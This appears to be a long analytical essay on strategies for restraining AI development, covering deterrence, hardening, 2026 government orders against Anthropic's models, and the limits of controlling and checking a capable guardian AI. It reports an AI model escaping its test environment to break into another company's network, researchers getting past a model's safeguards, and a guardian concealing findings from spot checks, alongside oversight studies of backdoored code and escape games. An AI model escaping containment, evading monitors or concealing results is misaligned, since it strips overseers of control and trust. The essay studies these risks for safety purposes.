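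Deterrence depends on recognising a dangerous project in time. It was easy to imagine rivals spotting one enormous training run, but it is harder to imagine them spotting thousands of copies of an existing model doing research in a data center that also serves customers. Leaders may also misjudge the risks. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that officials who fear falling behind may accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI. Officials willing to take that risk might also gamble that the other side won't strike.

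"Superintelligence Strategy" argued in 2025 that the great powers already faced a threat of mutual sabotage. The leading developers have kept racing since then, so the threat has not yet been enough to stop them. It may still work later, when a state believes that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Even then, its advocates don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they think it would give states a reason to accept inspections while it lasts.

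### Hardening the world

The remaining approach is to accept that some dangerous AIs will exist and make it hard for them to do harm. Defenders could repair insecure software, watch for new diseases and protect power stations. Many developers and governments can share this work, and an AI doesn't have to overpower anyone to do it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether defensive AIs that follow their owners' intentions could stop hostile ones that are able to take over the world.

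The law restricts the defenders. A defensive AI has an owner who is liable for what it does, so it can't break into a stranger's server to remove a hostile program. But a hostile AI can spread to any machine it can hack, and hire people with stolen money. The defenders do have advantages, such as legal income, public credibility and help from the authorities. An AI that worked for the police or the army could have more freedom, but then citizens would have to trust it and the politicians it answered to.

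The same analysis rates the current balance as strongly in favor of the attacker in biology and moderately so in computer security, though it calls these ratings speculative. It also warns that an attacker may need only one success. If victory in a single domain is enough for a takeover, strong defenses elsewhere don't help. Suppose there are five such domains and the defenders have a 90 percent chance of holding each. Their chance of holding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. They can improve their odds by adding layers of defense within each domain. Three independent layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks would let through one attack in a thousand, raising the chance of holding all five domains to about 99.5 percent. However, a very capable attacker may find a single weakness that all three layers share.

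Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AIs that resemble brains, has argued since 2022 against relying on good AIs to stop bad ones. There may be no good ones for a time, if nobody has learned to steer or control such systems. Even if good ones exist, he thinks an out-of-control AI has advantages over them. It can steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and start wars, pandemics or blackouts. It also doesn't have to wait for people with different beliefs and goals to agree on what to do. Greater total strength wouldn't necessarily save the defenders, because they might not know they were in a fight. Byrnes gives the example of Stalin, who ended up ruling all other Russians even though together they could obviously have crushed him.

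Byrnes's first reason would defeat any plan that relies on AIs, including a guardian. His reason about unequal advantages is more specific. It is strongest where attackers do damage quickly and defenders must ask permission, and weaker where defenders can prepare. A hospital that has already repaired its software doesn't need anyone's consent when the attack comes, and careful developers may have far more computing power than a rogue AI could steal. Hardening can gain time against early or clumsy attempts, but Byrnes gives good reason not to depend on it once many people can run a very capable AI.

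Even if developers learn to align their AIs, the danger may remain, because some owners will want to use them to attack. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd argues that unless somebody performs a pivotal act, AIs that can improve themselves will spread to many owners, and the first owner to attack will probably win by hiding and growing quickly. He later added that the first groups to control such AIs would probably see this coming and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. If he is right, hardening alone would still end in the single act that Critch wanted to avoid. To prevent that, governments would also have to limit the number of owners, through treaties or chip controls.

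Better AI may make little difference to whether people can block an AI project before it is deployed. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* observes that with enough political support, people can already do this without using any AI. Without that support, blocking the project would be illegal, and an aligned AI that obeyed the law couldn't do it either.

### What governments did in 2026

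In June 2026, the US government showed how far its power reaches at home. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within a day it shut off both models for everyone. The order lasted less than three weeks. The government partly relaxed it on 26 June and then lifted it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

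The reason was a fear of cyberattacks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that researchers at Amazon had reportedly got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic said other models on the market could perform the same tasks, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

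One department took two of the world's strongest models out of use with a single letter and no AI enforcement, which supports the view that a willing government needs almost no AI to restrain the companies under its jurisdiction. OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations vetted by the government.

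But these measures mostly restricted who could use a finished model. A company can keep training an AI that it isn't allowed to sell, so stopping a rival means stopping it from building the model. The June order also affected development, because it denied Anthropic's own foreign employees access to the models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the Commerce Secretary's letter of 26 June exempted those employees and a list of trusted partners. To stop development altogether, a government would have to keep such an order in force for years and inspect the company's data centers for compliance.

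It would also need a firmer legal basis. An executive order issued shortly before had said that it did not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers this the order's most important clause. The Commerce Department therefore used export controls, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls a strained fit for a model that customers use over the internet. Export rules cover information released to a foreigner, and a model's future answers don't exist yet. A rule creating a category for the models themselves might have helped, but the administration had withdrawn it in May 2025.

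Anthropic complied at once, but a company that fought such an order in court might have delayed it. The Center for American Progress argues that the episode turned the government's voluntary framework for testing new models into de facto licensing. The government completed that framework in August without publishing it. Secret, improvised rules let a government act quickly, but they keep other countries from checking what it is enforcing, and a treaty would depend on such checks.

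The same order stopped foreigners from using American models but not from building their own. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind the leading American ones, so a restriction that binds only American companies leaves strong rivals free to continue their work. Stratfor warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models.

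Using this power also weakens it. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026), a technology industry source said that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. If they turn to Chinese models instead, Washington will have less influence over what they use.

The United States can slow Chinese developers, its main foreign rivals, more by restricting chips than by restricting access to its models, at least while China can't make the best chips itself. Yet the administration was willing to loosen its controls on advanced chip sales to China while it cut off close allies from Anthropic's models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, called the move against Anthropic "baffling".

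The order also interfered with hardening. Many allied governments were already relying on Mythos for computer security, and Chatham House notes that the ban extended to cyber defenders in partner countries. Hardening requires wide access to some of the same dangerous abilities that chip control and inspection aim to restrict. A government that pursues both has to decide quickly and accurately whom to trust, and in June 2026 the first list took two weeks to produce.

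In 2026, a government could restrain developers on its own territory by sending a letter, but it had no comparable power over developers elsewhere. Only the Chinese government could stop a Chinese developer this way. The smaller steps can therefore greatly lower the enforcement threshold if both governments want to restrain their companies and can check on each other. If either refuses, the other must fall back on chip controls that may last a few years, sabotage that may start a war, or an AI much stronger than an inspector would need.

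## Whether useful abilities arrive before dangerous ones

If a government refuses to restrain its AI developers, stopping them may take a much stronger AI than an inspector would need. Whether people could control such an AI depends partly on what it is good at. One that is brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at hacking and persuasion might be easy to contain. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI so lopsided can be strong enough to stop rival developers, because he thinks abilities tend to develop together. Ngo expected AIs to surpass people at mathematics and much of science well before they sought power or could take it. They debated this in September 2021, and events in 2026 have tested part of each view.

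### Red cars and blue cars

The debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky kept returning to what different tasks have in common. Yudkowsky's example was a system that drives red cars. If it becomes very good at that, it will also be able to drive blue cars, even if it never trained on one. Training keeps whatever internal patterns do well at the task, and the patterns that work for a red car are very close to those that work for a blue one. Developers could still ask for a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to. That refusal would be a success of alignment, so the system's safety would not come from weakness.

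Yudkowsky took his evidence partly from the brain, which has regions for vision and movement but none for designing cars, although people design cars. He also cited an old disagreement with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AIs to need separate training for each field. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, then generalized more than even Yudkowsky had argued. In his view, people prove theorems with the same reasoning their ancestors used to make hand axes and deal with one another. An AI that learned to prove theorems well enough might therefore become good at manipulating people.

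The color of a car makes no difference to driving it, so the example settles the question only if proving theorems and seizing power are nearly as similar as driving two cars of different colors. The human case is weaker evidence than it looks, because humans did not evolve to prove theorems and had to use abilities that evolved for other purposes. An AI trained on proofs from the start might develop the skill in a different way.

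Ngo said that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any creature able to see could also hear. But he thought Ngo was making the opposite mistake, imagining abilities as more separate than they are because he didn't know what proving theorems involves. His claim is hard for others to assess, since he admitted he'd had little luck explaining what the tasks have in common.

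Yudkowsky's side has not softened its view. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that he co-wrote, holds that a superintelligence is very likely to behave as if it had goals. That could still leave room for a guardian if there are useful AIs well below superintelligence.

### A scientist without ambitions

Ngo reasoned that evolution had optimized human brains very little for doing science and a good deal for things like taking over a tribe. He concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky granted that this was literally true in a broad sense, but thought Ngo would overestimate how far developers could push an AI's scientific ability before it also became capable of taking over.

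After the debate, Ngo wrote a document that he and Yudkowsky discussed in its margins. In it, he also pointed to the record of earlier AIs. Programs had beaten people at chess, Go and the video game StarCraft, and had solved the problem of predicting how proteins fold, but were useless for almost anything else. He expected this trend to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

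Ngo's claim was about motive as well as ability. He suspected that people want power mainly because seeking it resembles what they evolved to do, so an AI with a different history might not want it. That would help anyone trying to align a guardian, but not a developer who relies on control.

In one of Ngo's examples, developers train an AI on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. The AI might understand the data superbly but forget what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to work for longer. Yudkowsky replied that a language model called TransformerXL had trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase but said he would be a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

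This gap has since narrowed a great deal. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, describes Anthropic's model Claude as reliable enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. But he notes that AI companies train their models for broad autonomy, so the skill did not appear by accident. Ngo's forecast depended on developers leaving this skill out, but they had strong commercial reasons to include it because customers want an AI that can finish a long job. Useful and dangerous abilities may therefore arrive together even if nothing about intelligence requires it.

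### Why a proof saves nobody

Yudkowsky never thought that proving theorems was especially dangerous. In the debate, he imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory. He said developers could then plausibly save the world by building a "shallow" mind that memorized an enormous number of patterns from practice proofs and searched very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but he thought it was possible given his view of intelligence.

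There are no such aliens, and he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of mathematics. He said that if there were one, it would immediately become the obvious line of research.

Ngo hoped that much of science would turn out to be like theorem proving, but Yudkowsky thought science was considerably riskier. A machine can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. An AI doing science must also form hypotheses about the real world, which requires it to model that world. On most accounts of science, it must also devise experiments, which means planning actions for their consequences.

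Ngo answered that these differences are a matter of degree. He said an AI that studied only the files from a particle collider would need to know very little about the people who built it. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that analyzed data it had not helped collect might be less dangerous than an active scientist, though he thought it could still become one by accident. But he again saw no pivotal act that such an AI could perform, and he argued that a safe system is no help if it cannot save the world.

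Yudkowsky made the clearest prediction in the comments on Ngo's document. He wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. Mathematicians had been trying for more than 150 years to prove this hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. Yudkowsky was not so fine with the idea of an AI designing nanomachinery, meaning molecular machines that factories made of proteins could build. He called the two "legitimately different orders of problem" and said it was no coincidence that only nanomachinery had a path to pivotal impact.

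On this view, the ability to make large changes in a complicated world is what makes an AI both useful for stopping rivals and dangerous, so useful abilities could never arrive safely before dangerous ones. But which abilities are useful depends on whether the AI has to act alone. Nanomachinery is useful to a guardian that does, while one backed by governments might only need to read logs and notice inconsistencies, which requires some modelling of the world but no inventions.

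### The mathematics of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point at which the speed becomes infinite, within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by one of the company's internal systems that it can. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a million dollars each, and Quanta Magazine reported the result in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

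On 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result about Navier–Stokes. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that this would have been huge news if Alpöge hadn't released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. He had found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

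Claude had human help in proving the Riemann hypothesis. In the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he set the direction by choosing to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and that he found the right situation to try this in. After that, Claude far outpaced him. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on this as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest thing the human mind does.

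So AIs became extraordinarily good at mathematics and the world did not end, which is what Ngo had forecast and what Yudkowsky had said he could accept. Evidence separates two views only to the extent that one of them made it more likely:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | Ngo is right) / P(evidence | Yudkowsky is right)

Suppose someone in 2021 thought Ngo and Yudkowsky were equally likely to be right. Ngo expected such results, so their probability might be 90 percent if he is right. Yudkowsky only allowed for them, so it might be 60 percent if he is right. The odds then move from 1:1 to 3:2, which raises the chance that Ngo is right from 50 to 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but any fair choice gives Ngo a modest gain, because Yudkowsky had named this theorem as one an AI might prove. Their predictions differ over the design of molecular machines, and neither proof is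 anything like such a design.

The kind of AI that found the proof matters more here than the proof itself. Yudkowsky's relatively safe route to a hard theorem was a specialized system with no deep understanding, and Ngo's examples from chess and Go were specialized too. The proof came from Claude, a general model that people also use to write software and run long jobs on their computers, so superhuman mathematics arrived alongside many other abilities. This fits the comparison with red and blue cars, but it doesn't prove that the mathematical ability produced the others, because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude for many kinds of work.

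The fact that no AI has seized power is also weak evidence that useful abilities arrive before dangerous ones. An AI might refrain because it can't, because it doesn't want to, or because it expects people to catch it, and only the first reason would show that dangerous abilities lag behind. An AI's proof of a theorem is equally compatible with all three.

Yudkowsky did not find the result reassuring. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AIs very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AIs. He compared the result to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. No one can make a weapon from uranium at that level, but the same production line may be able to enrich it further. This is consistent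 with what he wrote in 2021, because he sees the danger in the method, not the theorem. His argument also differs from the one about cars. Two abilities could be quite separate inside any one model and still arrive close together because the same training method produces both.

Snider drew the opposite conclusion. He argues that superhuman research came before broad real-world autonomy, a coincidence that was lucky for safety. He takes this as evidence that there is a period when AIs can automate safety research without being too dangerous to trust with it. A commenter asked what "broad real-world autonomy" meant and how research differed from it, apart from the absence of a robot body. Another replied that everything depends on whether alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. If it is much harder, developers could have an AI that excels at mathematics and speeds up AI development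 but is still very far from lasting progress on alignment.

Snider's window is also for research, but a guardian has to act against its rivals. If that means breaking into their computers, hacking is the ability whose timing matters.

### Hacking did not wait

The case for controlling an untrusted AI excludes any AI that is wildly superhuman at hacking or persuasion. As an example of such hacking, Redwood Research describes code that seems innocent to every reviewer but triggers an unknown flaw in the operating system, through a mechanism too obscure for people to follow. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected useful AIs to come without such skill, because hacking should improve roughly in step with general ability unless developers train hard for it.

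In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave them access so that they could repair their own software. Companies benefit from making their products sound formidable, and people in the industry told Mike Masnick (2026) of the technology site Techdirt that the tool was good and useful but not magical. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiles the public evidence for the research group Epoch AI.

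Whether a model's hacking skills are useful before they are dangerous depends largely on whether it can find flaws before it can exploit them. Finding a flaw might mean noticing that a program doesn't check the length of a file name. Exploiting that flaw means constructing a file name that gives the attacker control of the machine, which can be much harder. Organizations that want to repair their own software mainly need to find flaws, while a saboteur also needs to exploit them.

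Suppose that in April a model could exploit software flaws as well as the earlier trend had predicted for October. The model would still be far from wildly superhuman. The jump also wouldn't show that hacking had advanced faster than other skills, because the model may be ahead of trend in several fields at once. It would therefore be consistent with Greenblatt and Shlegeris's forecast. But a developer that had planned its safeguards around the trend would be unprepared for a dangerous skill that arrived six months early.

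Evidence from later in the year is less reassuring. According to Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a leading model can now carry out an entire attack on a real network alone. It scouts the target, breaks in, maintains its access, steals passwords, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines and takes control of the whole network. Human professionals can do all of this too, and Booz Allen, a consultancy, has a commercial interest in alarm about such attacks. But the report also describes an incident in July 2026 that bears directly on control, in which an AI model discovered new flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into the live network of another company, Hugging Face.

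Control relies on countermeasures such as test environments, and this test environment failed. How much the failure reveals about the control limit depends on how well the builders had sealed the environment and how soon somebody noticed. People did find out, which Greenblatt and Shlegeris would count in control's favor, but only after the model had reached somebody else's computers. Yudkowsky feared that an AI would escape onto the internet and build something smarter than itself there, and this model did roughly the first half of that.

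The order of events also weakens Snider's case. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April and the escape came in July, while the great mathematical results came between September and November. Announcement dates are a rough guide, since companies use models internally before announcing them. Still, the two abilities seem to have arrived within the same year, with no sign that mathematics came well before hacking.

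Yudkowsky's remark about things that people can definitely test suggests a reason. Software can check whether a proof is valid or an attack on a practice computer got in, so developers can let an AI attempt both kinds of task millions of times and automatically reward success. Designing molecular machines is harder to test because somebody has to build them and see what they do. Persuading a minister is also hard to test, because developers can't run millions of trials on one person. If easily tested skills advance fastest, then hacking should arrive early, like mathematics, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris were too optimistic in expecting it to keep pace with general ability. Persuasion, the other skill they worry about most, would then arrive later, which would be good news.

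Booz Allen adds that anyone who tests a model by itself will underestimate its risk, because the risk comes from the model together with its tools, the software that runs it and its freedom to act. A guardian's makers would supply all of these. A model that is below the control limit as an adviser could exceed it when given a network connection and used for hacking.

### An inspector and a saboteur

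Suppose we describe an AI with two numbers instead of one, each from 0 to 100. Its research skill, R, covers reading code, following a long argument and noticing that records contradict each other. Its hacking skill, H, covers breaking into computers and escaping from them.

An inspector checks data centers for banned training runs in countries that have agreed to let it in. It needs an R of at least 60, but only enough hacking skill to recognize a tampered log, say an H of 20. A saboteur shuts down the projects of countries that have not agreed to anything. It also needs an R of 60 to understand what it has found, and an H of 85 to get past the rivals' defenses.

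Hacking threatens containment more directly than research skill does, so let it count double. The makers can control the AI as long as

H + R/2 ≤ 110.

The saboteur scores at least 85 + 30 = 115, so no saboteur strong enough for its job is also controllable. An inspector with exactly the skills it needs scores 20 + 30 = 50, far below the limit.

But developers may not be able to choose the two skills separately, and the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky bears on whether they can. The table shows what happens to an inspector with an R of 60 if hacking skill rises with research skill at different rates.

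| How hacking develops | H when R is 60 | Score (limit 110) | Can the makers control the inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at half of research skill | 30 | 60 | Yes, even if R rises to 100 |
| It equals research skill | 60 | 90 | Yes, until R passes about 73 |
| It runs 25 points ahead | 85 | 115 | No |

The top row is close to what Ngo hoped for. The middle row is the case of the red and blue cars, where each skill brings the other with it in full. The inspector's window exists in both rows, though it is much narrower in the middle one. So even if Yudkowsky is right that abilities come together, people could still have a controllable inspector, because it does its work at a level where even the unwanted hacking skill is manageable.

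An AI would fail to become a useful inspector before it became dangerous only if its hacking ability developed well ahead of its other abilities. Mythos Preview and the July escape are therefore more worrying for inspection than the proof of any theorem. The makers of an inspector in the bottom row would have an AI that could break out of their computers, even though they never wanted it to hack anything. They could train it to refuse, but then they would be relying on alignment.

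Separating the skills doesn't help with the saboteur, which needs both, so its makers can only raise the limit. If better countermeasures raised the limit from 110 to 120, a saboteur with an R of 60 and an H between 85 and 90 would be controllable. That small range would disappear if rivals improved their defenses until the job required an H of 95, or if connecting the saboteur to the internet lowered the limit by 15 points. The inspector has an advantage here too, because it can work behind a barrier that lets out only its verdict.

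A single scale of capability hides these differences because it gives both guardians the same range in which they are strong enough to stop rivals yet weak enough to control. The inspector can work only in states that have agreed to inspection, where political agreement has already achieved most of what is needed to stop rivals. Elsewhere, governments that want to disable a project might prefer human hackers to an AI, because they know how to supervise people.

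Two numbers are still far too few to describe an AI's abilities. An inspector may have to compare satellite images and photographs of cooling towers, while hacking consists almost entirely of reading and writing text. A model that handled text much better than pictures would therefore be better suited to hacking than to inspection, the opposite of what a guardian's makers would want.

An AI inspector also has to be more reliable than an AI that is trying to break out. An inspector that is wrong about one site in fifty may miss the one that matters, whereas the other AI can succeed even if most of its attempts fail, as long as nobody notices them.

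## How far people can check an AI stronger than they are

An AI inspector could fail by missing a data center or by breaking out of its computers. To catch the first kind of failure, people have to judge whether the AI's work is any good. To guard against the second, they have to prevent harmful acts, which they may be able to do without being able to judge the work. A bank guard, for example, can stop an accountant from walking out with the cash without knowing whether the accounts are right.

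The control limit depends only on how well people can prevent an AI from doing harm, and it is lower if they do this poorly. But a guardian's makers also have to judge its work. An AI that could find every rival would stop none of them if nobody could tell its good reports from its bad ones, so being poor at judging its work in effect raises the enforcement threshold.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

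In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, to claim that people couldn't verify an AI's proposal for a pivotal act. He cites practical experience of research and development, where he finds checking work far easier than producing it in virtually every field. Engineers may need years to design a better battery but only days to measure how much charge it holds. Christiano also expects early transformative AIs to carry out big projects by combining skills they learned on small tasks that gave quick feedback, and to work alongside many people at first. People could then check the work at many points.

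In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives two more reasons to doubt that people can check a stronger AI. The first is that a powerful AI considers options people would never think of, so they can't list in advance what to look for. The second is that its output passes through a vast and poorly understood world before it takes effect, so people can't predict the consequences by examining the output. A plan for stopping rivals, for example, affects people in other countries, who react to it, so engineers can't test it on a bench as they would a battery.

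Who is right depends on what people need to establish. One example, which anyone can inspect, is enough to show that something exists, but to show that nothing of a certain kind exists, people have to cover every case, including those nobody thought of. Users can see within a minute that a program opens their files, but to be sure that no attacker can break into it, they would have to consider every input an attacker might try. Writing a secure program may even be easier than checking one, because the programmer can keep to simple constructions that she knows are safe, while the checker must deal with whatever she wrote. The checker can reject anything complicated and ask for a simpler version. This makes checking reliable but limits the AI to work it can present simply, and Yudkowsky thinks no work that people can check is powerful enough to save the world.

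Mathematics is the most favorable case for Christiano's view. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step mechanically, so when Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, nobody had to trust Claude in order to accept it. The same would be true if a scheming AI had written the proof. People only have to trust the checker and make sure the formal statement means what they think it means.

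If a guardian AI reported a hidden AI project at a certain address, inspectors could go and look. But its most important report might be that no hidden project exists anywhere. To check that, inspectors would have to search everywhere, which is the job they gave the AI because they couldn't do it themselves.

The report still tells them something. Suppose officials put the chance of a hidden project at 10 percent, and an honest guardian would find such a project nine times in ten and never raise a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.1 percent:

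0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011.

If there is also a 20 percent chance that the guardian would conceal a project it had found, it would reveal a real project only 72 percent of the time, and a clean report would leave a 3 percent chance that one exists. Officials could test the guardian's skill by hiding dummy projects and counting how many it finds. The test would be a weaker measure of its honesty, because a guardian that could recognize the dummies might report all of them and conceal the real project.

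Spot checks have the same weakness. They are good at catching careless work but poor at catching a well-placed deception. If the guardian skips 150 of the 400 data centers it should inspect and reports that it found nothing, people who re-inspect ten sites at random have about a 99 percent chance of picking at least one that it skipped, provided they can tell whether the AI read the logs there. But if it inspected every site and lied about only one, ten re-inspections have a 2.5 percent chance of finding the lie.

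### Plausible research that is wrong

Wentworth thinks AI is more likely to lead to disaster through bad work than through deception. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he uses a deliberately simple model with two stages, an early transformative AI of roughly human ability and then a superintelligence. Supporters of control hope people can use the early AI to work out how to align the superintelligence. In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers typical, a company asks its AI for a solution and gets "slop", work that looks fine but is wrong. Nobody can test the solution on a superintelligence without risking everyone's life. The company's researchers, who have only worked on weaker AIs, miss the mistake and build the superintelligence.

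He doubts that the obvious remedies would help. If the researchers ask the AI to attack its own proposal, it may give them arguments that sound good but have fatal gaps, because satisfying those researchers is easier than solving the problem. An AI that tends to flatter may find clever reasons why the team's favorite ideas will work. Even if somebody examines the AI and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, its solution can still be wrong.

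Wentworth also doubts that today's methods will carry over to later AIs. If an AI thought at such length that its notes resembled the records of a whole society, nobody could read more than a tiny part, and spot checks would miss the context. The notes might also have little to do with the results, just as a charity's staff might constantly discuss reducing poverty while the charity has quite different effects.

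He concludes that control research has little effect on the total risk, because most of the danger comes from the later AI. Let s be the chance that an early AI schemes successfully and causes a catastrophe, and r the chance that a later AI does so if the early one did not. Then

P(survival) = (1 − s)(1 − r).

Wentworth considers 2 to 20 percent a sensible range for the chance that early AIs scheme successfully. If that chance is 10 percent and the risk of catastrophe from other causes is, say, 90 percent, the chance of survival is 9 percent. Controlling early AIs perfectly would raise it only to 10 percent, whereas halving the risk from other causes would raise it to about 50 percent.

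Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than, say, 20 percent of all safety research effort. He thought that preventing early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research was robustly good, and that anyone who would ignore the problem bore some of the burden of proof. He also counted getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, though researchers had mostly studied the simpler problem of preventing catastrophes. He thought control probably reduces the risk even from "moderately superintelligent" AIs. He gave no detailed estimate of how much scheming matters, partly because that would require forecasting, for example, whether escaped AIs might push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control.

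About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but not debated it, and he was content to leave it there. He thought Shlegeris had not answered the core of his critique, but admitted that he hadn't argued strongly for his own belief that scheming in early AIs will be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems.

Wentworth's argument is weaker for a guardian than for a research AI. A working guardian keeps everyone from building the later AI, so it doesn't need a correct theory of how to align one. It is also dangerous from its first day if it schemes. Shlegeris's priority is therefore the right one while the guardian is operating. But people would presumably use that time to look for a theory of alignment with the help of AIs, and they could end the delay too early if they accepted a plausible wrong answer.

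Carlsmith is more hopeful about checking research because some of it resembles ordinary science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. They can evaluate such work with experiments or formal methods. Conceptual research is harder to check because people can test it only by thinking about it, and they already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith would have AIs do much of the empirical work first and use the results to improve the methods for judging the rest. He expects some help from companies that want to automate other kinds of work, because they face similar evaluation problems.

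He also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process behind it. A reader who can't follow string theory may still trust a textbook because several professors wrote it. People often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so they have to rely more on the work itself. A guardian would have to answer empirical questions, such as whether a building contains 10,000 chips, and questions that may be partly conceptual, such as whether a rival's new training method is dangerous.

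### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Researchers can study the prevention of harm by letting a weaker AI supervise a stronger one and counting how often it succeeds. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set this up as a contest between a "Guard" and a usually more capable "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. Language models played four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out through discussion which other player is secretly eliminating them.
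- In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question and a judge decides between them.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful function in a program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to prevent it, and another model narrates what happens.

Each model received two ratings for each game, one as Guard (G) and one as Houdini (H), on the Elo scale that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

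p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 percent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They could then estimate how much a gain in general ability improves each side's play.

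Next they calculated how well people could oversee an AI 400 points above the strongest model they trust. This can be done in steps, with the trusted model vetting a slightly stronger model, which then vets a stronger one, and so on. But every step must succeed, so if each of three steps has an 80 percent chance, all three succeed only 51 percent of the time. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were low.

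| Game | Estimated success with a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rate in Debate overstates how well oversight works, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. As the gap grows, success rates in the other games fall further, while the rate in Debate stays near 50 percent.

The games also differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In Debate, greater ability helped the judge but gave the debater almost no advantage. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker much more than the inspector. Abler attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they didn't hide them any better. Engels and colleagues recommend arrangements that favor the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the AI being overseen.

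In some games, such as tic-tac-toe, extra intelligence eventually stops helping, because two perfect players always draw. A guardian's makers would like its opportunities for harm to be limited in the same way. A guardian that inspects rivals and can send out only a verdict comes fairly close. One that sabotages a rival through a connection to its network does not, because a more intelligent guardian can always find more to do there.

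The downward trend in these results is more informative than the exact numbers. The figure for Wargames is not a forecast that a real AI would escape nine times in ten, because Engels and colleagues told the models to play the villain, the backdoors were often obvious to humans, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out. The success rates for chains come from lines fitted to single games, and the steps in a real chain may depend on one another.

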